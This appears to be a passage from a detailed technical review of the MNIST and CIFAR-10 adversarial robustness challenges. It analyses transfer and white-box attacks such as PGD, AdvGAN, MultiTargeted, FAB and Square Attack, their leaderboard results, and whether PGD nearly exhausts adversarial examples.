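$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac13\sum_{j=1}^{3}L(\theta_j,\,x+\delta,\,y),$$

where $\theta_1,\theta_2,\theta_3$ are the weights of the three copies. A perturbation that exploits a quirk of one copy raises only one of the three terms. A perturbation that raises all three is more likely to exploit something the copies have in common, and the secret model, as a fourth network from the same code, probably shares it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the report on a later contest, recommends attacking an ensemble of source models when the attacker can't query the target at all.

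PGD on the public model alone left the secret model with 97.79% accuracy, so using three copies roughly tripled the number of errors, from 221 to 646. The ensemble may not account for the whole increase, because results from a single copy also vary with the networks and the attack settings. In the lab's paper, a 40-step PGD attack on one adversarially trained copy left 96.0% accuracy, almost two points lower.

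### AdvGAN

In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network, the generator $G$, to produce the perturbations. The generator takes an image $x$ and outputs a perturbation $G(x)$ in a single pass, whereas PGD runs a new search for each image.

During training, the altered image $x+G(x)$ goes to two other networks. One is the classifier under attack. The other is a discriminator $D$, which learns to distinguish altered images from real ones. The generator learns to minimize

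$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{GAN}}+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{hinge}},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the relative weight of the terms. The first term, $\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}$, is small when the classifier gives a wrong answer. Xiao and colleagues used a margin between logits for it. The other two are

$$\mathcal L_{\text{GAN}}=\mathbb E_x\log D(x)+\mathbb E_x\log\big(1-D(x+G(x))\big),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{hinge}}=\mathbb E_x\max\big(0,\|G(x)\|_2-c\big).$$

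Here $D(x)$ is the probability the discriminator assigns to $x$ being real. The discriminator is trained to raise $\mathcal L_{\text{GAN}}$, and the generator is trained to lower it by making altered images look real. The hinge term penalizes perturbations whose overall size exceeds a chosen bound $c$. It does not limit the change to each pixel, so Xiao and colleagues also applied the budgets of 0.3 and 8.

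The contest gave no credit for realistic images, but AdvGAN's discriminator also seems to have made the attack stronger. Against undefended MNIST networks, AdvGAN succeeded 98.3% of the time with all three loss terms and 91.1% without the discriminator.

To attack a model with hidden weights, Xiao and colleagues first train a substitute to reproduce its outputs, a process called distillation, and then train the generator against the substitute. In the static version, they train the substitute only on the target's outputs for unaltered images. In the dynamic version, they alternate between training the generator to fool the current substitute and querying the target on the generator's new images to train the substitute on the outputs.

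The second version, dynamic distillation, worked better than static distillation. On three undefended MNIST networks, it raised attack success rates from 30.7%, 66.6% and 87.3% to 93.4%, 90.1% and 94.0%. On two CIFAR-10 networks, the rates rose from 10.3% and 13.3% to 78.5% and 81.8%. Evidently, a substitute can match the target on ordinary images and still differ from it a great deal on attacked ones.

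Xiao and colleagues do not explain how they built their contest entry. Dynamic distillation needs fresh answers from the target in every round, but the lab gave answers only by email, so they more likely trained the generator against the public model and submitted the results. They report that AdvGAN reduced the public model's accuracy to 88.93% when it had access to the weights.

If that is what they did, AdvGAN's examples transferred unusually well. They caused 1,107 errors on the public model and 724 on the secret one. In the same paper, PGD on cross-entropy caused 634 errors on the public model, while the lab's seeded version of that attack caused 221 on the secret model. AdvGAN uses one generator for every image, so it may be less able than PGD to tailor a perturbation to the quirks of a single network, but Xiao and colleagues did not test this.

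### CIFAR-10: nobody beat the lab's own attack

The CIFAR-10 leaderboard has only the four entries that the lab put there on the first day:

| Attack | Source network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | public model | 63.39% |
| PGD, margin loss | public model | 64.38% |
| FGSM, margin loss | public model | 67.25% |
| FGSM, margin loss | ordinarily trained network | 85.23% |

The table was unchanged in August 2018, eight months after black-box entries closed. Under the rules, any valid attack that reduced accuracy below 63.39% would have gone to the top, so nobody can have submitted one. The table doesn't show how many people tried. Some may have been put off because the method that had worked for Tramèr on MNIST requires several adversarially trained copies of the network, and training copies of the wide CIFAR-10 network takes a lot of compute.

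### Which network makes the best substitute?

Among the seeded attacks, the better source network seems to depend on the dataset. Examples from the ordinarily trained network transferred better than examples from the public model on MNIST, but much worse on CIFAR-10.

The evidence for the MNIST half is thin. Only one pair of seeded attacks differs in the source network alone. PGD on cross-entropy left 96.81% accuracy with the ordinarily trained source and 97.79% with the public model, a difference of 98 images out of 10,000. The 40-step PGD attack in the lab's paper, built on an adversarially trained copy, left 96.0%, which is lower than either, though on a different target. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which introduced another form of adversarial training called TRADES, also reported evidence against the MNIST ranking. Networks trained with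 TRADES produced stronger transfer attacks than ordinarily trained ones on both datasets. The MNIST ranking may therefore be specific to the networks the lab used.

On CIFAR-10, the matched pair is FGSM on the margin loss, and the gap is 18 points, with 67.25% for the public model as source and 85.23% for the ordinarily trained network. The paper's transfer experiments confirm it. Mądry and colleagues trained independent copies of each kind of network, built examples on one with 7-step PGD, and tested them on another. The results for the wide networks were:

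| Target's training | Unaltered images | Source: ordinary training | Source: FGSM training | Source: PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 79.7% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 56.5% | 0.0% | 71.6% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 86.0% | 86.3% | 64.2% |

In every row, accuracy fell most when the source had the same kind of training as the target. Examples from an ordinarily trained source lowered the PGD-trained network's accuracy by only 1.3 points, although they fooled an ordinarily trained target every time. A defender who tested the PGD-trained network only with ordinary sources would have reported 86.0% robust accuracy for a model that white-box PGD reduces to 45.8%. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) warns against this mistake because the success of a transfer attack depends heavily on how similar the two models are.

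Mądry and colleagues also concluded that greater network capacity makes attacks transfer less. Their evidence for PGD-trained networks is that accuracy on adversarial examples transferred between two narrow networks was 57.7%, compared with 64.2% between two wide ones. But the wide network was also more accurate on unaltered images. The transferred examples lowered the narrow network's accuracy by 21.7 points and the wide one's by 23.1, so the extra width seems to have improved general accuracy, not resistance to transfer. Between ordinarily trained networks, widening both made transfer more effective, and accuracy fell from 6.6% to 0.0%.

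Later attacks narrowed the gap between sources on CIFAR-10 but did not close it. *Adversarial Example Games* (2020) reports attacks on the two public models using sources without PGD adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, four existing transfer attacks produced error rates of 16.0% to 17.2%, compared with 12.9% on unaltered images. The paper's new method reached 21.6%. The lab's seeded PGD attack had reached 36.6% on the secret model with an adversarially trained source. The new method trains a generator and a classifier against each other, so its source was not an entirely ordinary network either. On MNIST, the same method reached an error rate of 5.9%, about as high as Tramèr's first entry, which again suggests that the kind of source matters less there.

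### Why training matters to transfer

For a small perturbation $\delta$, the change in the target's loss is approximately

$$L_t(x+\delta)-L_t(x)\approx g_t\cdot\delta=\|g_t\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2\cos\varphi,$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient of the target's loss at the image and $\varphi$ is the angle between that gradient and the perturbation. A transferred example does little if it is nearly perpendicular to the target's gradient, or if the target's gradient is small. Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, studied both factors. They argue that the angle between two models' gradients is fundamental to transfer, and they use differences in gradient size to explain why examples may transfer better in one direction than in the other.

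This could account for the CIFAR-10 results, where examples made on the PGD-trained wide network lowered the ordinarily trained network's accuracy by 15.5 points, while examples made on the ordinarily trained network lowered the PGD-trained one's by 1.3. Adversarial training trains a network to respond weakly to small input changes, which favours small gradients. It would also help explain the results if gradients were better aligned between networks trained the same way than between networks trained differently. Both are plausible, but the lab's measurements do not establish either for the networks in the contests.

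The lab trained each MNIST network twice from different random starts and measured the angle between the two networks' gradients for the same test image. With ordinary training, the gradients were somewhat aligned, whereas gradients for two randomly chosen images were uncorrelated. With FGSM training, the two networks' gradients were much less aligned, and transferred examples fooled the second network less often. The lab also tracked the loss along the path from the original image to the attacked one. The second network's loss began to rise soon after the first's in ordinarily trained pairs, but rose later and less steeply in FGSM-trained pairs.

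These measurements support a link between alignment and transfer, but they include no PGD-trained network. They also include no pair of networks with different kinds of training, which is the comparison that matters for the leaderboards. The measurements carry over poorly to CIFAR-10, where PGD examples built on one FGSM-trained wide network reduced the accuracy of its independently trained copy to 0.0%, so FGSM training gave no protection against transfer between copies.

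The small MNIST advantage of ordinary sources, if it is real, may have a different cause, though the lab did not test this explanation. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their adversarially trained MNIST networks had learned to output zero for pixels below certain brightness thresholds. Where every filter outputs zero, the gradient for that pixel is also zero, so a gradient step does not change the pixel, even if a larger change would carry it over the threshold. An ordinarily trained network has no such thresholds, so an attack built on it changes more of the pixels, and some of those changes may cross a threshold in the secret model.

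## How did the leaderboards change once the weights were public?

Once the lab released the weights, attackers could compute the secret models' gradients instead of relying on those of a substitute model. The lab put standard attacks on each white-box leaderboard the day it opened, and these beat every transfer entry. On CIFAR-10, a single 20-step PGD run left 47.04% accuracy, compared with 63.39% for the best transfer attack. On MNIST, 100-step PGD with 50 random restarts left 89.62%, compared with 92.76% for AdvGAN. Outside researchers then lowered the CIFAR-10 figure to 44.03% by 2019 and the MNIST figure to 88.00% by 2021.

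The submission format stayed the same, but entrants could now check every image against the model before sending the file.

### The two tables

The MNIST leaderboard has six seeded entries and twelve from outside the lab:

| Attack | Submitted by | Date | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Local Attack | Siyuan Yi | 30 August 2021 | 88.00% |
| PCROS Attack | Chen Wan | 28 October 2020 | 88.04% |
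| Adaptive Distributionally Adversarial Attack | Tianhang Zheng | "29 February 2019" | 88.06% |
| PGD with output-diversified initialization | Yusuke Tashiro | 15 February 2020 | 88.13% |
| Square Attack | Francesco Croce | 14 January 2020 | 88.25% |
| First-order adversary with quantized gradients | Zhuanghua Liu | 16 October 2019 | 88.32% |
| MultiTargeted | Sven Gowal | 28 August 2019 | 88.36% |
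| Interval Attack | Shiqi Wang | 28 February 2019 | 88.42% |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack, several settings merged | Tianhang Zheng | 13 January 2019 | 88.56% |
| Interval Attack | Shiqi Wang | 6 January 2019 | 88.59% |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack | Tianhang Zheng | 13 August 2018 | 88.79% |
| First-order attack on the logit difference for an optimally chosen target label | Samarth Gupta | 23 May 2018 | 88.85% |
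| PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts, cross-entropy | the lab | 6 November 2017 | 89.62% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts, margin loss | the lab | 6 November 2017 | 89.71% |
| PGD, 100 steps, cross-entropy | the lab | 6 November 2017 | 92.52% |
| PGD, 100 steps, margin loss | the lab | 6 November 2017 | 93.04% |
| FGSM, cross-entropy | the lab | 6 November 2017 | 96.36% |
| FGSM, margin loss | the lab | 6 November 2017 | 96.40% |

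One entry is dated 29 February 2019, a day that did not exist, and almost certainly belongs to 2020. With that correction, every outside entry set a record on the day it arrived. If 2019 were right, the next four entries would all have been weaker than an attack already on the leaderboard. But *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) reported that its result of 88.36% ranked first.

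Surprisingly, a single FGSM step was slightly less effective along the secret model's own gradient than along another architecture's. The first left 96.36% accuracy, while Tramèr's step along the other architecture's gradient had left 94.36% in the transfer phase. The brightness thresholds described earlier cause zero gradients, which could explain the difference. Using many steps and restarts more than made up for this disadvantage.

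On CIFAR-10, the top two scores below are the ones that Gowal and colleagues give for 2019:

| Attack | Submitted by | Date | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiTargeted | Gowal and colleagues | 2019 | 44.03% |
| Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) | Croce and Hein | 2019 | 44.51% |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack | Tianhang Zheng | 21 August 2018 | 44.71% |
| PGD, 20 steps, 10 restarts, cross-entropy | Tianhang Zheng | 24 August 2018 | 45.21% |
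| PGD, 20 steps, cross-entropy | the lab | 10 December 2017 | 47.04% |
| PGD, 20 steps, margin loss | the lab | 10 December 2017 | 47.76% |
| FGSM, margin loss | the lab | 10 December 2017 | 54.92% |
| FGSM, cross-entropy | the lab | 10 December 2017 | 55.55% |

### The gains in images

On MNIST, the model classified 162 fewer of the 10,000 test images correctly under Guided Local Attack than under the strongest seeded attack. On CIFAR-10, the model classified 301 fewer correctly under MultiTargeted than under the lab's best PGD run.

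The lab had run its MNIST attack from 50 starting points for each image and its CIFAR-10 attack from only one, so these two numbers don't show that the CIFAR-10 model was easier to attack. When Zheng ran 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10 with 10 restarts, accuracy fell to 45.21%. That attack accounts for 183 of the 301 images, and later attacks for the other 118. Measured from a single PGD run on each dataset, the drop was larger on MNIST, at 452 images, although the MNIST run had five times as many steps.

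The MNIST gains were also very uneven. Gupta's entry, the first from outside the lab, fooled the model on 77 more images than the lab's attack, nearly half of the eventual gain of 162. None of the eleven later records added more than 20 images, and four of them added four or fewer.

Most of the leading attacks changed only one part of PGD: the loss it maximizes, the point where it starts, or the direction of each step.

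### Which wrong class to aim for

According to its title, Gupta's attack used a loss that raised the logit of one chosen wrong class relative to the correct one, whereas the usual margin loss uses whichever wrong class currently scores highest. It isn't clear from the title how he chose the class. Fifteen months later, Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind submitted MultiTargeted, an attack that avoids the choice by trying every wrong class in turn. They used a one-dimensional example to explain why it can beat ordinary PGD.

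Take an image with a single pixel, three classes and a linear classifier. The correct class is 0, and the attacker may change the pixel by any $\delta$ between −1 and 1. Suppose the wrong classes trail the correct one as follows (the numbers are invented, but they behave like those in the paper's example):

$$z_1-z_0=-1+0.8\,\delta,\qquad z_2-z_0=-1-1.2\,\delta .$$

The classifier makes a mistake when either difference is positive. Class 1 comes closest to the correct class at the right-hand edge, $\delta=1$, where it still trails by 0.2. Class 2 leads by 0.2 at the left-hand edge, and adversarial examples exist only where it is ahead of the correct class, which is when $\delta$ is below about −0.83.

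The margin loss is the larger of the two differences. To the right of zero it equals the first and rises to the right, and to the left of zero it equals the second and rises to the left. Its graph is a V with the lowest point at zero. PGD climbs whichever side it starts on. From a start on the right, it reaches $\delta=1$ and stops at an image that the classifier still gets right. From a start on the left, it reaches $\delta=-1$ and succeeds. A random start has a one-half chance of falling on the left, so two restarts succeed with probability

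$$1-\left(\tfrac12\right)^2=75\%.$$

MultiTargeted maximizes a different objective in each of its two runs. The first run maximizes $z_1-z_0$ and fails at the right-hand edge. The second maximizes $z_2-z_0$, which increases linearly to the left, so it reaches the adversarial example from any starting point and the attack succeeds 100% of the time.

Restarts work reasonably well on this example, since ten of them would all fail only about once in a thousand attempts. But the useful side of the V can be much narrower. In a second example from the same paper, two PGD restarts succeed only 25% of the time, so each start has about a 13% chance. If only one start in a thousand led to an adversarial example, 50 restarts would succeed about 5% of the time.

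Gowal and colleagues repeated the experiment on a million random linear classifiers with three classes. When an adversarial example existed, PGD with two restarts found one 96.16% of the time. It failed only in cases where just one of the two wrong classes could overtake the correct one, and in those cases it succeeded 92.39% of the time. Such cases matter for robust models because a good classifier leaves few wrong classes that can overtake the correct one. They also proved that on a linear classifier with $C$ classes, MultiTargeted always finds the best attack within $C-1$ runs, which is nine for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

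The proof doesn't cover deep networks, but it applies approximately when a network is close to linear within the budget. A linear model has the same gradients everywhere, so Gowal and colleagues tested for linearity by computing the gradients of all the logits at a hundred random points around each of ten test images. The gradients were nearly the same across these points for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, but not for the lab's MNIST network.

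MultiTargeted reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 44.05% with 180,000 gradient computations per image, while carefully tuned PGD reduced it to 44.51%. PGD was slightly stronger on MNIST with 1.8 million computations per image, reducing accuracy to 88.21% compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted. The leaderboard scores of 44.03% and 88.36% come from a combined version that adds the margin loss to the nine class-by-class losses and cycles through all ten. The same method also took first place on a similar leaderboard for a TRADES network.

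So an attack that works by aiming at each class was less effective on MNIST than extra restarts with an ordinary loss. Yet Gupta's entry gained a lot there with a similar loss, which is odd. The leaderboard doesn't record how many steps or restarts he used, so part of his gain may have come from a longer search.

### Where to start

If most starts lead to the same dead end, another remedy is to choose starts that differ more. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, found that PGD's usual uniformly random starts have very different pixels but produce almost identical network outputs. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the average distance between the logits of two uniform starts for the same image was 0.38, and two PGD steps from each start raised it only to 0.43.

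Their method, output-diversified initialization, spreads the starts out in the logits instead. Before each PGD run, the attack draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for every class. Call the list of weights $w$ and the logits $f(x)$. The attack then takes a few steps to raise the weighted sum of the logits:

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi\Big(x^k+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, w^{\top} f(x^k)\big)\Big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the usual projection back into the budget. If the weights are 0.9 for truck and −0.7 for cat, these steps push the image towards truck and away from cat, whatever it really shows. PGD on the margin loss then takes over. The next restart draws new weights and sets off in another direction. With two such steps, the average distance between starts rose to 6.41.

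Some directions are useless because a weight may favour the correct class, so a single diversified start can do worse than a single uniform one. The benefit comes from using many starts. With 20 restarts and the same total number of steps, replacing uniform starts with diversified ones lowered accuracy on the secret CIFAR-10 model from 46.06% to 44.45%. On MNIST, accuracy fell only from 90.31% to 90.21%, a difference of ten images.

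The CIFAR-10 comparison slightly overstates the gain. Tashiro and colleagues used the margin loss in both runs, but the lab's seeded attacks had already done better on this model with cross-entropy. Zheng's PGD entry reached 45.21% with cross-entropy and only 10 restarts. Compared with that entry, the gain is 76 images instead of 161, which is still large for this leaderboard.

Tashiro and colleagues suggest that their method helped more on CIFAR-10 because that network is less linear, but Gowal and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 networks were more linear than the MNIST networks near test images. Near-linearity may better explain why the method helped more. In a linear network, random changes to thousands of pixels mostly cancel, because some raise a logit and others lower it. All uniform random starts therefore give similar logits, and only a coordinated change can separate them.

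Tashiro and colleagues' strongest attack on MNIST used 50 diversifying steps and 950 PGD steps from each of 1,000 starts, and reduced accuracy to the 88.13% shown on the leaderboard. On CIFAR-10, they used 10 diversifying steps, 140 PGD steps and 20 starts to reduce accuracy to 44.00%, leaving three fewer images correctly classified than MultiTargeted did.

Interval Attack, from *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2019), also changes where PGD starts. It replaces the ordinary gradient, which describes the loss at only one point, with a slope that summarizes a small box around that point.

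They obtained the slope from symbolic interval analysis, a technique for proving facts about networks. Given a range for each input, it carries two parallel linear bounds through the network, layer by layer, so that the true output lies between them. In their example, the input $x$ ranges from 0 to 1 and the analysis bounds the output between $2x$ and $2x+3$. The interval gradient is the shared slope, 2, which does not reflect how the output fluctuates between the two lines.

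The bounds are always valid but grow looser as the box grows, so the size of the box matters. If it is too small, the interval gradient tells the attacker nothing new, and if it is too large, the loose bounds point in the wrong direction. The attack handles this at every step:

1. It starts with a small box around the current image and computes the bounds.
2. If the bounds prove that no input in the box fools the network, it enlarges the box and tries again, up to half the perturbation budget.
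3. It moves the image along the interval gradient and clips it to the budget.
4. If the network now gives a wrong answer, the attack is finished.

If the attack has not succeeded after a fixed number of steps, ordinary PGD continues from the point reached. *MixTrain* (2018) introduced the method and tested it on two fully connected MNIST networks. The method then appeared on the leaderboard twice, with 88.59% in January 2019 and 88.42% in February.

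Wang and colleagues also used it to challenge the lab's argument that PGD's final losses are close to the worst possible because they cluster together. They repeated the lab's test on two images, with 100,000 random starts for each. PGD failed from every start on both images, with losses between 0 and 1. Interval Attack succeeded from more than 50,000 of its 100,000 starts and reached much higher losses. A tight cluster of PGD losses therefore doesn't prove that there are no higher losses nearby. However, they chose the two images from those on which PGD fails and Interval Attack succeeds, so the experiment doesn't measure how common such images are.

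Their headline figure for the challenge model is a relative gain of 61%, with Interval Attack fooling it on 11.6% of images and PGD on 7.2%. But the lab's PGD entry with 50 restarts had already fooled it on 10.38%, so the relative gain over that attack is about 12%, or 120 images.

### Moving images together

*Distributionally Adversarial Attack* (Zheng, Chen and Ren, 2018) took first place on both leaderboards in August 2018 by changing the direction of PGD's steps. PGD attacks each image separately. Zheng, Chen and Ren instead treated the test images as samples from a distribution and tried to shift the whole distribution in a harmful direction. In practice, they attacked images in batches of 100 to 200, and each image's step depended on the others in its batch.

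Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss at image $x_i$, and $M$ the number of images in the batch. The more successful of their two versions moves each image by

$$x_i\leftarrow\Pi\Big(x_i+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(g_i+\frac cM\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big[K_{ij}\,g_j+\tfrac2h\,(x_i-x_j)\,K_{ij}\big]\Big)\Big),\qquad K_{ij}=e^{-\|x_i-x_j\|_2^2/h}.$$

The weight $K_{ij}$ is close to 1 for two similar images and close to 0 for two very different ones. The first term in the square brackets adds the gradients of similar images, so a direction that harms several of them gets extra weight. The second term pushes similar images apart. The constant $c$ controls how much the batch matters, and with $c=0$ the formula is exactly PGD.

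On MNIST, a single run of this attack left the model with about 90.5% accuracy, compared with 92.5% for a single run of PGD. With 200 steps and 50 restarts for each, the gap shrank to 0.7 percentage points (88.79% for the new attack and 89.49% for PGD), so restarts evidently give PGD much of the benefit of the batch terms. PGD with momentum, which averages successive gradients, left 89.29%.

The batch terms are very small. Zheng and colleagues chose $h$ so that two images at the median distance get a weight of $1/M$, which is 0.005 in a batch of 200. The terms can still have a large effect because the sign function discards size. Where the MNIST network's brightness thresholds make a pixel's own gradient zero, any nonzero contribution from the batch still moves the pixel by a full step. This may be why the method helped on MNIST, though Zheng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

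It would also explain why the method barely improved on PGD on CIFAR-10, where a single 100-step run reduced accuracy to 44.98%, compared with 45.09% for the same run of PGD. Zheng and colleagues offer another explanation, that photographs are too varied for a batch of one or two hundred to represent their distribution. They used 10 restarts to get their leaderboard score of 44.71%.

In January 2019, a week after Interval Attack took the MNIST lead, Zheng regained it by three images with an entry that combined results from several settings. His last entry, which was misdated, was an "adaptive" version that lowered the model's accuracy to 88.06%.

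### Two searches unlike PGD

PGD searches for the highest loss within a fixed budget, while Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) searches for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. Croce and Hein (2019) designed FAB, described in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, so that one run gives results for every budget. At a budget of 8, for example, the attack succeeds on an image if the smallest change it found is 8 or less.

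FAB treats the network as linear around the current image. The boundary between the correct class $c$ and a wrong class $l$ is then a flat surface, and its distance in the ℓ∞ norm is

$$d_l=\frac{|f_l(x)-f_c(x)|}{\|\nabla f_l(x)-\nabla f_c(x)\|_1}.$$

Suppose that cat trails the correct class by 2.4 and the denominator for cat is 60. The boundary with cat is 0.04 away on a 0–1 scale, or about 10 on the CIFAR-10 scale, which is outside the budget. If truck trails by 3.0 with a denominator of 100, its boundary is only 0.03 away, or about 7.7, which is inside. Truck is the better target even though its logit is further behind. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

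The attack then repeats these steps:

1. It finds the nearest of these boundaries.
2. It computes the closest point on that boundary to the current image, and the closest point on it to the original image, keeping every pixel between black and white.
3. It moves to a weighted average of the two points, mostly the first, and overshoots slightly. The second point keeps the search from drifting away from the original.
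4. If the new image fools the network, it records the image and moves 10% of the way back towards the original.

The last step brings the search back close to the boundary, and FAB looks for a smaller change from there. After the final round, FAB searches along the line between the best adversarial example and the original for an adversarial example closer to the original.

FAB has no step size to tune. The scale of the logits doesn't affect it either, because multiplying them all by 100 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally. Defensive distillation relied entirely on that scale. The 2020 version of Croce and Hein's paper gives a later example, a CIFAR-10 network whose defense made cross-entropy gradients vanish. The network's accuracy was 90.2% under PGD and 0.3% under FAB.

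The lab's CIFAR-10 model did not have this weakness. FAB reduced its accuracy to 44.51%, the same as tuned PGD, while Distributionally Adversarial Attack left 20 more images correctly classified. A leaderboard for a single model is weak evidence of how an attack will do on others. Croce and Hein compared ℓ∞ attacks on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at five budgets each, 30 cases in all. With 100 restarts, FAB was the strongest or joint strongest in 17 cases and PGD in 12. Distributionally Adversarial Attack, with 50 restarts, was strongest in 8, but it left 60.67% accuracy on average, compared with 46.07% for PGD.

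Square Attack, which Croce and Hein developed with Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion, uses no gradients. It begins by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each brighter or darker than the original by the maximum allowed. It then picks a square at a random position, resets the change inside it to plus or minus that maximum, and runs the network on the result. The attack keeps the new square only if the margin loss has risen. The squares shrink as the search goes on.

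Like SignHunter, Square Attack relies on repeated queries, so vanishing gradients don't hinder it. In January 2020 it reduced the MNIST model's accuracy to 88.25%, seven fewer correctly classified images than under the previous best attack. Croce and Hein later included both FAB and Square Attack in AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for testing defenses.

### What plain PGD could reach

Several of these attacks also searched far longer than the lab had. The table compares the number of gradient computations that each allowed per image, which is the number of steps multiplied by the number of runs:

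| Dataset | Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PGD, as the lab ran it | 5,000 | 89.62% |
| MNIST | PGD, tuned | 5,000 | 89.03% |
| MNIST | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 10,000 | 88.79% |
| MNIST | PGD with diversified starts, tuned | 1,000,000 | 88.13% |
| MNIST | PGD, tuned | 1,800,000 | 88.21% |
| MNIST | MultiTargeted, combined version | 2,000,000 | 88.36% |
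| CIFAR-10 | PGD, as the lab ran it | 20 | 47.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, tuned | 200 | 45.18% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD with diversified starts | 400 | 44.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD with diversified starts, tuned | 3,000 | 44.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, tuned | 180,000 | 44.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | MultiTargeted, combined version | 200,000 | 44.03% |

The tuned PGD figures come from Gowal and colleagues, who wanted to know how much of the progress needed a new method. They searched over losses, step sizes and ways of turning a gradient into a step. They often used Adam, an optimizer that scales each pixel's step by the recent history of its gradients instead of moving every pixel by a fixed amount. They often began with a step size of 0.1 and cut it tenfold halfway through the run and again at three quarters.

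On MNIST, a tuned attack fooled the model on 59 more images than the lab's attack, without any additional steps or restarts. Running the tuned attack 360 times as long added another 82, for a total of 141 of the 162 images that separate the lab's attack from the final record. The long run took 1.8 million gradient computations for each of the 8,821 images on which the attack failed, or about 16 billion in total, which was possible only because the MNIST network is so small.

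This version of PGD never appeared on the leaderboard, although it was stronger than anything listed there until Tashiro's entry in February 2020. Gowal and colleagues also combined it with both versions of MultiTargeted, keeping the best result for each image, which lowered the model's accuracy to 88.18%. The combination fooled the model on only three more images than PGD alone, so the three attacks mostly succeeded on the same digits.

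On CIFAR-10, extra computation stopped helping sooner. Tuned PGD needed 900 times as much computation to lower accuracy from 45.18% to 44.51%, and diversified starting points did slightly better with a tiny fraction of that computation. Lowering accuracy by the remaining half a point required a different loss or different starting points.

### The last entries

Three of the later MNIST records are known mainly by their names. Zhuanghua Liu's "quantized gradients" gained four images in October 2019. The name presumably means that the attack rounds each gradient entry to one of a few levels, whereas PGD keeps only the sign. Chen Wan's PCROS Attack gained two images in October 2020, and Siyuan Yi's Guided Local Attack gained four in August 2021. The leaderboard doesn't describe either of these two attacks beyond its name. Guided Local Attack was still in first place when the lab stopped accepting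 MNIST entries on 3 May 2022.

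## Why did accuracy fall only modestly?

Outsiders' attacks lowered accuracy further than the lab's strongest opening attack by 1.62 percentage points on the secret MNIST model and 3.01 points on the secret CIFAR-10 model. Either few further adversarial examples existed, or attackers failed to find them. The evidence fairly clearly supports the first explanation for CIFAR-10 but is mixed for MNIST, because the MNIST model's gradients obscure some of the information an attacker needs.

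### Had PGD already found nearly everything?

The lab trained both models against PGD, so an attacker could make large gains only by finding adversarial examples that PGD misses. In their paper, Mądry and colleagues looked for signs of such examples. They took five test images from each dataset and ran PGD on each from 100,000 random starting points within the budget until the loss stopped rising. They did this for both ordinarily and adversarially trained networks. For every image, the final losses formed a narrow cluster without outliers, and the losses were much lower for the adversarially trained network.

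The runs ended at altered images that were about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. Along a straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. PGD was therefore reaching many separate peaks of about the same height.

From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that first-order attacks, which use only gradients of the loss, will not find significantly higher losses than PGD does. A network that resists PGD would then resist all first-order attacks. They compared this to cryptography, where a cipher counts as secure if no attacker with feasible computing power can break it. They conceded that isolated maxima with much higher loss might exist, and claimed only that first-order methods would rarely find them.

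The experiment is strong evidence about random starts for the ten images it covers. If 100,000 runs produce no outlier, the chance that a single run produces one is probably below 3 in 100,000. But ten images are very few. On the MNIST leaderboard, 50 PGD runs fooled the model on 290 more of the 10,000 test images than one run did. On those images the outcome depended on the starting point, either because the final losses varied more or because they were clustered on both sides of the point where the model's answer changes. Five randomly chosen test images would include none of the 290 about 86% of the time.

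Tashiro found that random starts produce nearly identical network outputs, so even a hundred thousand of them may cover only a small part of the outputs possible within the perturbation budget.

The leaderboards test the conjecture on all 10,000 images, and the result depends on which PGD attack is the baseline. On MNIST, Zheng's adaptive attack, the best later one that almost certainly uses gradients, fooled the model on 156 more images than the lab's own PGD with 50 restarts. The difference is only 15 images when the baseline is the longer, tuned PGD attack that Gowal and colleagues ran. On CIFAR-10, the best published attack, PGD from diversified starts, beat tuned PGD by 51 images. A well-tuned PGD attack therefore came within about half a point of every later gradient-based attack on both models. Zheng and colleagues also tried two older gradient-based methods, DeepFool and the Jacobian-based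 Saliency Map Attack, and found both models robust to them within the pixel budget.

The conjecture is false for some individual images. Interval Attack succeeded on two MNIST images on which PGD had failed from 100,000 starting points, though the leaderboard suggests that such images are rare.

PGD with a fixed loss isn't the most efficient gradient attack. In *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022) compared switching between loss functions during a run with using one loss throughout. Switching gave the stronger attack on all 25 robust models they tested, which were for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They suggest that it works by making the search visit images further apart. Each run had 100 steps and no restarts, so the comparison shows which search is better in short runs but provides little evidence about the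 results of very long ones.

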